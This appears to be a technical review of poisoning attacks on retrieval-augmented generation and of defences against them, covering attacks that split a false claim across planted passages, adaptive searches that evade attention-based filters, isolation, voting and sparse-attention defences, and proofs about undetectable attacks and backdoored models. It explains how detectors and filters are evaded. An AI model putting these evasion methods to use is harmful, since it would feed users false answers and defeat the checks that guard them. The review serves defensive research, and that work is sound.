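Optimising one pair of additions for all questions did no better than picking additions at random from the pool of authoritative-sounding phrases that the optimiser searched, and on MS MARCO it did worse than using no additions. The pattern is similar across the three models in the ablation. The average attack success rate (ASR) over nine combinations of model and question set was 46% with no additions, 50% with random ones, 48% with the pair optimised for all questions and about 85% with additions adapted to each question.

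The large gain therefore came from the search on individual questions, which tries up to 25 versions and stops when one works. Trying any 25 varied additions would probably produce some of this gain. There is no comparison with 25 random additions per question, so it is unclear how much the optimiser contributes beyond the extra attempts.

The published figures for these stages also conflict. For MS MARCO with Gemini, the team reports that 51.9% of successful attacks needed only the general additions. Since 83.3% of attacks succeeded, those cases would make up about 43% of all questions, roughly twice the 22% in the table.

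The search matters even more for the AV Filter result. When the filter blocked a version that would otherwise have worked, the search tried up to ten other combinations of additions, within the same limit of 25, for one that got through. This makes the test adaptive, whereas the earlier attacks in the comparison did not try to evade the filter. The team did not test the two passages without additions against the AV Filter, so the 60–75% can't be attributed to dividing the claim.

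The paper also does not report how attention was distributed. It says the attack smooths attention patterns, which would fit the results, but gives no NPAS values or variances for the planted passages. The attack might have spread attention evenly, or shifted it to a genuine passage that the filter then removed. It might also have worked through attention heads whose effect is hidden by averaging. A table of the ten passages' scores before and after filtering would help distinguish these cases.

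### Would anyone notice the additions?

The additions in the published examples are easy to see because they look like database labels or system notes attached to ordinary prose, and would be out of place in an encyclopedia article or a travel guide. Some are instructions for how to treat a statement, which brings the attack closer to instruction-poisoning. The claim that each passage looks harmless in isolation is much more plausible for the 42% version than for the 88% version.

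The team did not test this directly. Human judges checked whether the model had given the target answer, but were not asked to pick out planted passages. None of the five filters measured perplexity or searched specifically for instructions and unsupported claims of authority. RAGForensics read the full text and caught some of the attacks, but it judged whether a passage pushed towards a wrong answer.

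The team tried to make simple pattern matching harder by varying the additions from one passage to the next. That might defeat a filter that looks for one exact phrase, but a classifier trained on many examples could learn the style the additions share. Ordinary web pages contain metadata too, so such a classifier would produce some false alarms, though how many is unknown.

A useful experiment would be to give moderators and text filters a mix of genuine passages, planted passages with additions and planted passages without them. If the additions were easy to spot, the attacker would have to choose between an obvious attack that usually works and a subtler one that fails more than half the time on two of the three question sets.

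### Gaps in the AV Filter test

The paper's appendix on defences describes the AV Filter but gives neither the variance threshold nor any limit on removals. Both could change the result substantially. With a high threshold, the filter would miss many attacks that Choudhary and colleagues' version would catch. The limit matters differently here than for repeated claims, because a single removal should break the inference if it takes out either planted passage.

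The filter cut the attack success rate of prompt injection from 55.3% to 9.2% on Natural Questions, so an inactive filter can't explain the new attack's success.

A more serious omission is that the paper doesn't name the model that supplied the attention weights. Gemini 2.0 Flash is closed, so the weights must have come from another model. If it was a small one, like the Mistral-7B that stood in for GPT-4o in the original tests, it may have failed to connect the two passages. Its attention would then be a poor guide to what moved Gemini's answer, and the attack could evade detection even if Gemini's own attention was concentrated on those passages. Repeating the test with an open model that supplies both the answer and the attention would rule this out.

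The reported bypass rate is the share of successful attacks that still succeed once the filter is on. The team says it ran the filters only on attacks that had already succeeded, so the bypass rate should equal the attack success rate with the filter divided by the rate without it.

| Question set | Reported bypass rate | Ratio of the two ASRs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 90.4% | 82.2% |
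| HotpotQA | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| MS MARCO | 65.9% | 72.0% |

The figures agree for HotpotQA but not for the other two datasets. On Natural Questions, a bypass rate of 90.4% would mean that at least 79.6% of all attacks succeeded under the filter, yet the reported ASR is 72.3%. They would be consistent if they came from runs in which the undefended ASR was 80% instead of 88%, but the paper doesn't mention such runs. The attack still beats the earlier ones by a wide margin on either measure, though the ASR is the safer figure to quote.

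### Access and cost

The attack needs far less access than the single-passage optimisation, which required the model's weights and the genuine passages and reached at most 35% against the AV Filter. The attacker submits the question and the two passages through the system's public interface and reads the answer. Only the final passages go into the corpus.

The team estimates that the attack needs about 42 calls to the target system per question. Of these, 40 are each question's share of a one-off search that takes 4,000 calls, spread over 100 questions. An attacker interested in just one question would need all 4,000, unless they reused additions from an earlier attack. The remaining 2.1 calls are the average for the search on individual questions, counting only successful attacks. A failed attack can use all 25 allowed calls, so the true average is a few calls higher.

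Even 4,000 calls is a modest number for a determined attacker, and the ablation suggests that the one-off search contributes little. The access requirement may be the greater obstacle, because the search assumes that a system treats text submitted with a question much like text it retrieves itself, and a commercial search product may handle the two separately. Thousands of similar queries could also attract the operator's attention.

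The attacker also has to guess how users will phrase the question. When the team reworded each question in five ways, Contriever, the retriever in the main tests, still fetched both planted passages 99.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that rewording doesn't prevent retrieval, but the test didn't check whether the model still gave the target answer. Additions selected because they worked with one wording and one set of genuine passages might work less well with others.

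### Are larger models easier to mislead?

The InceptionRAG team reports that larger models were more susceptible. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The team believes larger models are more likely to draw the false conclusion because they are better at combining facts from different passages, which smaller models often fail to do.

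This is plausible, since the attack depends on an inference the model has to make itself. It would also mean that better reasoning doesn't automatically protect against poisoned text. If a model reasons correctly from false premises, it still reaches a false answer.

But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because the models also come from different developers and periods and differ in training. There is also no clear order among three of the commercial models, whose ASRs on Natural Questions are 80.3% for GPT-3.5, 83.6% for Grok 4 Fast and 88.0% for Gemini. A better test would use several sizes from one model family and leave out the additions, since the attack might work better on a larger model because it follows instructions more reliably, not because it reasons better.

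Newer models could be more or less vulnerable to this attack. They are generally better at multi-step inference, which helps the attack, but they may also be better at noticing that a passage asserts its own authority without evidence, or that its conclusion conflicts with eight other passages. These tests instructed Gemini to answer from the context and limited its output to 100 tokens, which left little room to compare sources. Whether a model with enough room to compare them would reach the same false answer remains untested.

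## How can defenders respond, and what does each response cost?

Defenders can have the model answer from each passage separately, stop passages from influencing one another, combine several defences, or discard passages that contradict the rest. Answering from each passage separately has the best support, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee against any attacker who controls only a few passages. It needs about one model call per passage, and in tests by Choudhary and colleagues it lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points when there was no attack. Most of the other responses need fewer calls, but researchers have hardly tested them against attackers who adapt to them.

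### Answering from one passage at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an isolation defence that later work calls Certified Robust RAG. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but not the answers drawn from the other passages.

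For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a vote across the passages. Suppose nine genuine passages about the Sagrada Família produce five votes for "five" towers and two for "four", and the model says it doesn't know for the other two. A tenth, poisoned passage adds one vote. If that vote goes to "three", the result is 5–2–1. The attacker does better by supporting "four", but "five" still wins 5 to 3 however the passage is worded, because it gets only one vote.

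More generally, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of poisoned ones. Here the lead is three and there is one poisoned passage. A second poisoned passage would also push another genuine one out of the retrieved set. If the lost passage had supported "five", the genuine vote would be 4 to 2, and the attacker could use the two poisoned passages to force a tie.

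Free-text answers are harder to count, because "five" and "five of the six are finished" mean the same thing. Xiang and colleagues therefore count keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage, and the system ignores any answer of "I don't know".
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counting a keyword once per answer however often it appears.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
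4. The model answers the question again from those keywords alone, without seeing any passages.

With n answers, the threshold is the smaller of a × n and b, where the defender chooses a and b. If, for illustration, a = 0.3 and b = 3, the threshold in the Sagrada Família example is 2.4, because there are seven genuine answers and one poisoned one. A keyword must therefore appear in at least three answers. "Three" appears in only one, so it is dropped. "Four" appears in two genuine answers, so the attacker can bring it up to the threshold by including it in the poisoned answer, or keep it below by leaving it out.

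### What the certificate guarantees

To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every set of keywords that an attacker could cause the system to keep. They run the model on each set and record the worst answer. In the example, leaving other words aside, the two sets are "five" alone and "five" with "four". If the model answers correctly from both, no poisoned passage can make it answer wrongly. When the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are too many sets to check, so the question counts as uncertified.

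The guarantee holds for any text an attacker writes, in any position, even if the attacker knows the whole system. On RealtimeQA, the defence answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the guarantee applied to 38% of questions. An attack might also fail on many of the remaining questions, but that is not guaranteed.

The certificate holds only up to a stated number of poisoned passages, usually one in ten in these tests. Xiang and colleagues say that robustness is achievable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. Computing the certificate requires the correct answer and a clean retrieved set, so it can be used to evaluate the defence on a test set but not to check whether a live answer is safe.

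### What isolation costs

With ten passages, isolation requires 11 model calls instead of one, because the system answers from each passage separately and then writes a final answer. This suggests about k times the computation for k passages, but the increase can be smaller because each of the separate calls reads only one passage, so the total amount of passage text stays the same. The extra work is rereading the instruction and question and writing more answers. The ten single-passage calls can also run in parallel.

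Putting two passages in each call would halve the number of calls and give the model more text for each answer. But one poisoned passage would then control one answer in five instead of one in ten.

Keyword voting can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. Xiang and colleagues report no loss on RealtimeQA, where the undefended system scored 69%, but Choudhary and colleagues found a loss in most of their tests with search results. Averaged over five models and three question sets, accuracy without an attack was 55% with keyword voting and 62% with no defence. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 4% with keyword voting, compared with 7–8% with the AV Filter. Accuracy under attack was nearly the same, at 53% with keyword voting and 55% with the AV Filter when all tokens were counted.

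Xiang and colleagues also built a version for longer answers. For each token, the model makes a separate prediction from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities. One poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. When the two leading tokens have close totals, the system uses the token that the model would choose with no passages.

### HODOR and questions that need several passages

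*InceptionRAG* presents an attack that splits a false claim between two passages, and proposes an isolation defence against it called HODOR. The model answers from each passage separately, and HODOR takes the majority answer. Because the model never processes both halves of the claim together, it can't combine them. HODOR lowered the attack's success rate on all the question sets and models tested.

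HODOR also markedly lowered clean accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. It prevents the model from combining two statements, whether they are false or true. Some of the loss may come from the voting method. Xiang and colleagues warn that a plain majority vote does poorly on free-text answers because it can't match different wordings of the same answer.

*InceptionRAG* calls HODOR an adaptive defence because it is tailored to the attack, but does not describe any attack designed to counter HODOR. An attacker who knew about the vote could go back to stating the whole claim in each passage, which would win two votes out of ten.

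### Does isolation fail on HotpotQA?

Choudhary and colleagues say that isolation fails on tasks that require reasoning across passages. Their own HotpotQA results, in percent, are less clear:

| Model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, keyword voting | Clean accuracy, token-by-token version | ASR with keyword voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 51.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 21.0–25.0 |
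| Llama 2 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 44.6 | not tested | 15.8–17.4 |

Keyword voting raised clean accuracy by seven or eight points on two of the three models and lowered it by one point on the third. The gains could be partly luck, since the test used only 100 questions, but the results show no sign of the failure that Choudhary and colleagues describe. The token-by-token version lost ten points on both models tested, which does fit their account.

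The final step may explain the difference. Keyword voting gives the model words from several passages, so the model can still combine facts from different passages, which HODOR's vote doesn't allow. Some HotpotQA questions may also be answerable from one passage or from what the model already knows. Separating the questions that need two passages from the rest would test both explanations.

The ASR supports Choudhary and colleagues better. With keyword voting, it was 16–25% on HotpotQA, compared with 5–10% on Natural Questions, which used passages from the same Wikipedia corpus. They point out that a poisoned passage contains a complete answer, while a genuine one may contain only half. The voting threshold could add to the attacker's advantage. If eight of the nine genuine passages produce "I don't know", only two answers remain, and with a = 0.3 the threshold falls to 0.6, so every keyword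 that appears in even one answer passes, including the attacker's.

Isolation is weaker on HotpotQA's questions, but keyword voting still cut the ASR by at least two-thirds from undefended rates of 58–90%. Choudhary and colleagues say that the AV Filter had a lower ASR than keyword voting in every HotpotQA test. This is true when the filter counts the top five or ten tokens, but when it counts all tokens, keyword voting had the lower ASR in three of six tests. Keyword voting also had higher accuracy under attack than the AV Filter's best setting in four of the six.

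### Stopping passages from attending to one another

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) proposes SDAG, a defence that stops retrieved passages from attending to one another inside the model. A token in a passage can attend only to the instruction and to earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer can still attend to everything.

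SDAG needs only one run of the model and no retraining, but the defender must be able to control the model's attention, which rules out closed models accessed through an API. Dekel and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives the ASR in percent for Llama 3 with ten retrieved passages, both for SDAG and for RAGDefender, the text filter that looks for passages resembling one another.

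| Question set | Poisoned passages | No defence | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 66 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 77 | 50 | 28 | 19 |
| HotpotQA | 3 | 82 | 67 | 38 | 26 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 36 | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 47 | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Natural Questions | 3 | 55 | 43 | 20 | 14 |

SDAG works well against one poisoned passage but loses much of its effect against three. It also helped a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA from 52% to 19% when one of ten passages was poisoned. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the published tables list SDAG's ASR as 17%, 25% and 27% for what appears to be the same test, with Llama, Natural Questions and five passages.

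It is also unclear why SDAG works. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a poisoned passage corrupt the model's representation of genuine ones. But in their main tests with a single poisoned passage, that passage comes last, and tokens can attend only to earlier text, so it couldn't have affected how the model represented the genuine passages. Moving the poisoned passage to the start, where every genuine passage could attend to it, made little difference. With Llama and five passages, SDAG cut the ASR from 42% to 28% when the poisoned passage came first and from 45% to 27% when it came last. SDAG may instead help by keeping genuine content from influencing the model's representation of the poisoned passage, or by changing more broadly how the model processes the text.

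To measure how much the defense lowers accuracy when there is no poison, Dekel and colleagues gave three models only the genuine passages needed to answer multi-hop questions. Accuracy fell from 78–79% to 71–75%. After brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it rose to between 79% and 92%. They conclude that fine-tuning recovers the loss, but they compare the fine-tuned models with ordinary models that weren't fine-tuned. The same examples might have improved those models too. They also don't report how well the fine-tuned models resist poison.

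These results suggest that SDAG wouldn't stop the divided claim. If a model can still combine two true passages about 70% of the time, it can probably combine two false ones. However, SDAG could help an attention-based detector because it stops a poisoned passage's content from moving into the tokens of another passage, which is one of the indirect routes that NPAS misses.

### How SDAG did against adaptive attacks

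Dekel and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, both with Llama, Natural Questions and one poisoned passage. In the first, they gave GPT-4o the genuine passages and had it write a false passage that overlapped with them. In the second, they gave it SDAG's answer and let it revise the false passage to contradict that answer. With five retrieved passages, the attacks succeeded 17.8% and 17.4% of the time, compared with 17% for the ordinary attack in the main results.

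These attacks probably missed SDAG's weak point, because a much simpler strategy worked better. When the attacker chose whichever of five ready-made false passages most resembled the genuine ones, the ASR rose to 23% with Llama and from 26% to 33% with Mistral. Unlike the attack on the AV Filter, neither adaptive attack used the model's internal signals to guide a search. SDAG runs on open models, so an attacker could run such a search under the same attention restrictions.

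### Combining a filter with a vote

A defender can also run the AV Filter first and keyword voting on whatever passages remain. Choudhary and colleagues tested this with three models, three question sets and two attacks. The ASR averaged 1.22% over the 18 combinations and never exceeded 3%.

The improvement over keyword voting alone is hard to measure because keyword voting's average ASR is 7.5% in the table for this experiment but about 4% in the main results for the same models and questions. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, where the ASR is 6–17% in this experiment's table and 1–4% in the main results.

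The combination was also less accurate under attack than the AV Filter alone, averaging 59% compared with 61%. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions under prompt injection, where accuracy was 58% with both defences and 79% with only the filter.

The 1.22% figure applies to attacks designed without either defence in mind. If a filter misses 14% of poisoned passages, a vote fails on 10% of questions, and the failures are independent, 1.4% of attacks get past both. An attacker who optimises against both defences together would look for cases where both fail, so multiplying the rates would no longer be valid.

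Planting more passages weakens both the attention filter and the vote. Two poisoned passages can together draw more attention than one without triggering the filter, and they get two votes. An attacker might also try to make the filter discard a genuine passage, which would remove a vote for the correct answer.

The vote still limits the damage. If the attacker controls p passages and the filter removes at most r, the correct answer wins a simple vote when its lead among the genuine passages is greater than p + r. In the Sagrada Família example, a lead of three is enough to withstand one poisoned passage and one mistaken removal. Choudhary and colleagues didn't calculate this kind of guarantee for the combination, but it would be better evidence about an adaptive attacker than the 1.22% is. They also didn't test the combination on HotpotQA, where keyword voting is weakest.

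### Checking passages for consistency

Shen, Imana and colleagues presented the ReliabilityRAG defence at NeurIPS 2025. *InceptionRAG* tests it under the name MIS, for "maximum independent set". The defence uses a small language model to check for contradictions between passages, then keeps the largest consistent group. If six passages say that five towers are complete and one says three, the system discards the one that says three.

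Checking ten passages against one another for contradictions takes 45 pairwise comparisons, but the model that makes them is much smaller than the one that writes the answer. Planted passages can get past this filter by agreeing with one another or by not contradicting the genuine ones. InceptionRAG's divided claim often got past it.

A consistency check can also discard correct information when the facts change. If a sixth tower is finished today, most pages will still list five tomorrow. Giving more weight to newer or higher-ranked pages might help, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them.

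*RADAR* (ICML 2026) handles facts that change over time by adding a memory. It keeps a compact record of its current conclusions, rather than old web pages, and updates that record as new pages arrive. To separate reliable passages from unreliable ones, it represents them as a network and finds the minimum cut, the split that removes links with the smallest total weight.

A simple Bayesian calculation, which is not RADAR's own formula, shows the trade-off in any such memory. Suppose the system starts with odds of 9 to 1 that five towers are complete, and each new report of six is three times as likely if six is correct as if five is. After two reports the odds are even, and after three they favour six by 3 to 1. An attacker therefore needs three convincing passages instead of one, but the system also needs three genuine reports before it accepts a real change. According to its abstract, RADAR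 is more robust and gives better answers than existing defences on a new set of changing questions. The abstract doesn't mention attackers who plant false reports early, before the memory has accumulated much evidence.

### Who pays for the next move?

Each defence changes what the attacker has to do next:

| Defence | Main cost to the defender | Attacker's likely next move | Evidence against adaptive attacks |
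|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword voting | About 11 model calls for ten passages | Plant enough passages to win the vote | Certificate for a limited number of passages |
| HODOR | About ten calls, and worse multi-hop answers | State the whole claim in several passages | None |
| SDAG | Control of the model, and 3–7 points of multi-hop accuracy | Search for better wording, or plant more passages | Rewritten passages only |
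| AV Filter and keyword voting | Both sets of model runs, and some accuracy | Plant two or more passages | None |
| Contradiction filter | 45 comparisons for ten passages | Avoid contradicting genuine passages | The divided claim often succeeded |

Detectors and voting make attacks harder in different ways. An attacker needs better wording to evade a detector, and finding it takes computing time, though less as methods for finding it improve. Winning a vote requires more planted passages among those retrieved, each on a page that the search engine ranks highly. Suppose seven of ten genuine passages support the correct answer. If each planted passage displaces one of the seven, the attacker needs four to win, by 4 votes to 3. On an obscure question with only one supporting passage, a single planted passage could be enough.

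The defender also has to run the defense on every question, while the attacker only has to prepare content for the questions they target. With keyword voting, a service that answers a million questions a day would make 11 million model calls, even if attackers targeted only ten of the questions. It could make fewer calls by using isolation only for sensitive topics, such as health or money, but it would then have to predict which topics attackers will choose.

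Hiding the detector has few drawbacks for the defender, but secrecy did little to protect MELON in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. An attacker who doesn't know the AV Filter's threshold can aim for a variance well below wherever it is likely to be set, though this makes the attack somewhat less effective. A certificate doesn't depend on secrecy, because it holds even if the attacker knows everything.

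Randomising the detector could help more, particularly if the defender keeps records. If the system picks one of three detectors at random for each question, a planted passage that evades two of them still gets through two-thirds of the time. But over ten questions, the chance that it is never flagged is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%. With a single fixed detector, a passage that evades it once may evade it every time the same question comes up.

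Genuine passages would collect flags too. The AV Filter removes one passage from 24% of clean sets of ten, so it flags about 2.4% of genuine passages per retrieval. If those errors were independent, about 22% of genuine passages would have at least one flag after ten appearances. The defender would need to wait for repeated flags before removing a page from the corpus, and the planted passage would keep misleading people in the meantime. The errors may not be independent, because a genuine passage that answers a question unusually well could attract attention every time.

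## Must an attack that changes the answer be detectable?

An attack that changes the answer probably doesn't always have to be detectable. It will usually leave a trace when one planted passage has to override several genuine ones that agree. It may leave none when the question has only one good source, when the model already leans towards the false answer, or when the attack doesn't contradict the genuine passages. Choudhary and colleagues call the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth fundamental, but they support this with experiments and an informal argument, not a proof. Cryptographers have proved that certain detectors must fail, but their theorems mostly concern detectors that can't run the model and read its internals, or tasks designed to be hard.

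### The argument and its assumptions

Choudhary and colleagues state their claim at more than one strength. Early in the paper, they write that overriding the genuine passages "may" require detectable differences. In the conclusion, they write that a successful attack must have an anomalous influence on the answer. The stronger version needs four premises:

1. Poisoned passages are in the minority, so each needs unusual influence to change the answer.
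2. That influence shows in some signal the defender can measure.
3. The signal differs from what clean sets produce.
4. An efficient detector can find the difference.

They leave the last premise open and ask whether an attack could produce a signal that exists in principle but that no practical computation could find.

They also list four assumptions that limit the claim:

- Poisoned passages make up less than half of the retrieved set.
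- The genuine passages agree on the correct answer, and at least two support it.
- The defender can obtain attention weights, either from the answering model or from a substitute.
- The attack targets the content of the answer, with words that state or strongly imply the target answer.

All four are reasonable for a well-documented fact, such as the number of finished towers on the Sagrada Família. They are much less safe for obscure questions or open-ended requests.

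### Does a planted passage need unusual influence?

A simple model shows how much influence it needs. Suppose g genuine passages each push the model towards the correct answer with strength u, and p poisoned passages each push towards the false one with strength v. The model also has its own lean b towards the correct answer before it reads anything. The false answer wins if

p × v > g × u + b

Real models don't add up evidence this neatly. The table applies the formula to four invented cases, with u set at 1.

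| Case | p | g | b | v must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned passage against nine supporting passages | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| One against two | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Four against two | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One against two, with a model that leans towards the false answer | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

In the nine-to-one case, the poisoned passage needs nine times the influence of a genuine one, which would be hard to hide. In the last two cases, it needs only half as much.

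The four-against-two case arguably satisfies the assumptions. Only four of the ten passages are poisoned, but just two of the six genuine passages support the correct answer, and the other four don't address the question. The balance that matters is among the passages that address the question, and the corruption fraction doesn't measure it. If poisoned passages outnumber all the others, the genuine passages become the unusual ones. Choudhary and colleagues say that no defence can guarantee robustness in that case without an outside source of truth.

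None of the four assumptions rules out a model that already leans towards the false answer. A model trained when fewer towers were finished might still favour the old number, and a planted passage would only have to confirm it. Such a passage could change the answer without standing out.

The formula also explains a disagreement about how the number of planted texts affects stealth. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents planting only one text per question as a gain in stealth, while Choudhary and colleagues say that a smaller budget makes stealth harder. Both can be right, because a single text gives a moderator less to find but needs more influence, which makes it easier for a detector inside the model to catch.

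Attacks on tone or emphasis don't have to compete with the genuine passages. A planted passage might lead the model to describe the cathedral's slow construction as a scandal, or to recommend a particular hotel nearby. The genuine passages don't address either point, so the planted passage has no majority to outweigh. There may also be no target answer whose words attract attention. Choudhary and colleagues leave attacks on style for future work.

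### Does the influence look abnormal?

The second premise is nearly true by definition. If a passage changed the answer, removing it should change the answer back, and anyone who can run the system can test this. If several passages repeat the false claim, the defender may have to remove them together.

Measuring attention takes less compute than a removal test but is less reliable. For example, if a passage misleads a closed model but not the open model that supplies the attention weights, the AV Filter might miss influence that a removal test on the closed model would reveal.

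The harder problem is that legitimate passages can influence the answer as much as poisoned ones. Suppose a user asks when a village bridge opened, and only one of the ten retrieved passages, a local history page, gives a date, 1911. The answer depends entirely on that page, which probably draws most of the attention too. Now suppose a poisoned page that gives 1921 replaces it. If the two dates are equally plausible and the pages equally well written, a detector given only the question and the retrieved set can't determine which page is false, however much computing power it has. It would need outside evidence, such as another source or the website's track record.

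This case violates the assumption that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer. Choudhary and colleagues say that no defence can resolve an even split between true and false evidence without outside information.

InceptionRAG, the attack that splits a false claim between two passages, comes closer to testing whether an attack must be detectable when poisoned passages are a minority, since it poisons only two passages in ten. It often got past the AV Filter but did worse against some text filters. This suggests that attention variance doesn't reveal every successful attack, but it doesn't show that an attack can succeed without leaving any detectable signal.

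### Why stealth is hard in practice

Even when a hidden attack is possible in principle, a single poisoned text must meet several requirements that can conflict. It must rank highly for the question, read naturally, change the model's answer despite contrary evidence, and avoid triggering any detectors the defender runs.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) allows the attacker one document per target, and requires that document to both be retrieved and influence the generated answer. If it fails, the attacker has no other document to rely on, unlike an attacker who can insert several.

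Fluency takes separate effort. In *Confundo* (2026), researchers train a language model to write poison, and found that they still had to reward fluency explicitly to get natural text with few errors. The reward is the negative of perplexity, which for a text of n words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of ln Pr(word | the words before it))

If a model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses perplexity, computed with the small model GPT-2, to compare how stealthy attacks are.

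Low perplexity alone isn't enough to make a passage stealthy, because a passage can read smoothly and still contradict itself. In *MIRAGE* (2025), a language model ranks documents by how suspicious they look, using warning signs that include contradictions, awkward insertions and unexpected commands as well as garbled text.

Many earlier attacks didn't meet the fluency requirement. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that a simple perplexity filter can separate earlier planted passages from ordinary text with an AUC of at least 0.9. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which the best fluency measure scored only 0.675.

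The attacks probably differ, because a perplexity filter catches garbled strings much more easily than fluent false text. The 0.9 figure is therefore good evidence that some attacks neglected fluency, but weak evidence that an attacker must sacrifice it. The same paper introduces an attack, DirtyRAG, that doesn't require knowing the user's question in advance, and claims it withstands standard defences. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) goes further, claiming that attackers can use paraphrasing tools to bring the perplexity of poisoned text as close to that of human writing as they like.

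Choosing a filter's threshold is also difficult at an AUC of 0.9. Suppose the scores of ordinary and poisoned passages follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary passages would catch only about 30% of poisoned ones. With ten independent passages per question, it would still flag at least one passage in nearly 10% of clean sets.

A defender can combine signals, as Cheng and colleagues do with perplexity and text similarity. One detector may then catch a passage that was rewritten to evade another. But combining detectors also produces more false alarms. If three independent detectors each flag 5% of clean sets, at least one of them will flag about 14%.

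*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) suggests how internal detectors might work together. It tests attacks that make a language model ignore part of its input, reducing a text's influence instead of increasing it. The researchers looked for traces of these attacks using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values, and by checking for an unusual pattern in how attention carried information out of the hidden text. None of the attacks they tested suppressed the text across different cases while looking normal on both checks. When they optimised an attack directly against the attention check, the attention statistic stayed in its normal range, but the attack suppressed the text less. They say they haven't shown that this trade-off is fundamental, and that a future attack might suppress text across different cases and pass both checks.

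### How much difference is there to detect?

Detectability has an upper limit that doesn't depend on computing power. In Choudhary and colleagues' distinguishability game, the defender receives a clean set and a poisoned set in random order. Call the distribution of what the defender sees P₀ when the poisoned set comes first and P₁ when it comes second. No defender can win more often than

½ + ½ × TV(P₀, P₁)

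Here TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible observations. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Suppose the defender sees only whether each set's attention is even or uneven. Attention is uneven in 20% of clean sets and 70% of poisoned ones, and the two sets are independent. The probabilities are:

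| First set, second set | Poisoned set first | Poisoned set second |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven, uneven | 14% | 14% |
| Uneven, even | 56% | 6% |
| Even, uneven | 6% | 56% |
| Even, even | 24% | 24% |

The differences are 0, 50, 50 and 0 percentage points, so the total variation distance is 0.5 and the best possible win rate is 75%. The defender reaches this rate by choosing the uneven set when only one is uneven, and guessing otherwise. A defender who sees other features too might do better.

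The formula also gives a minimum distance for a known win rate. Choudhary and colleagues' defender won 78% of the time on average, so the average distance for the successful attacks they tested must have been at least 0.56. Existing attacks therefore leave a substantial difference, but this result gives no minimum for attacks that nobody has tried.

A defender can sometimes win the game through a shortcut that has nothing to do with influence. Many retrievers score each passage independently and keep the top k, so a poisoned passage gets in only by outscoring the passage it displaces. A defender who can run the retriever could compare the passages that differ between the two sets and choose the set with the higher-scoring ones as the poisoned set. Apart from ties, that defender would always win, even if the planted passage had no effect on the answer. Under a literal reading of the game,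 then, no poisoned passage that gets retrieved can be perfectly stealthy. Choudhary and colleagues' experiments avoid the shortcut by inserting the poison directly, and a deployed defender can't use it without a clean set for comparison.

### When a difference is too hard to find

A large statistical difference may still be useless to a defender with limited time. Cryptography depends on this gap.

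Suppose a program turns a secret 3-bit key into a 6-bit string, so it can produce at most eight of the 64 possible strings. A defender receives one string from the program and one chosen at random, and has to say which is which. The defender can list the program's outputs by trying all eight keys. If the eight outputs are all different, the random string is off the list 7/8 of the time, and the defender identifies it with certainty. Otherwise the defender guesses and is right half the time, for an overall success rate of about 94%.

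With a 128-bit key and a 256-bit string, the random string is almost never on the list, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every time. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years. If the program is cryptographically secure, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

Cryptographers call two distributions computationally indistinguishable when no efficient method can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT lecture, uses this idea to define an undetectable backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a dishonest trainer builds into a model. Choudhary and colleagues' definition of stealth also considers only efficient defenders, so an attack could be stealthy under their definition even if the total variation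 distance were close to 1.

The formal definition of "efficient" describes how computing time grows with the size of a problem, but a deployed system has one model and perhaps ten passages. A fixed limit on computation would be a more useful standard, such as ten times the amount needed to answer the question.

### Ball and colleagues on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models have no efficient filter for harmful prompts. Their main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set number of steps and that extra processors can't speed up. The standard example is

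r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r repeatedly, t times in total, and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, the puzzle protects an encrypted instruction hidden in the choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The specially built model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

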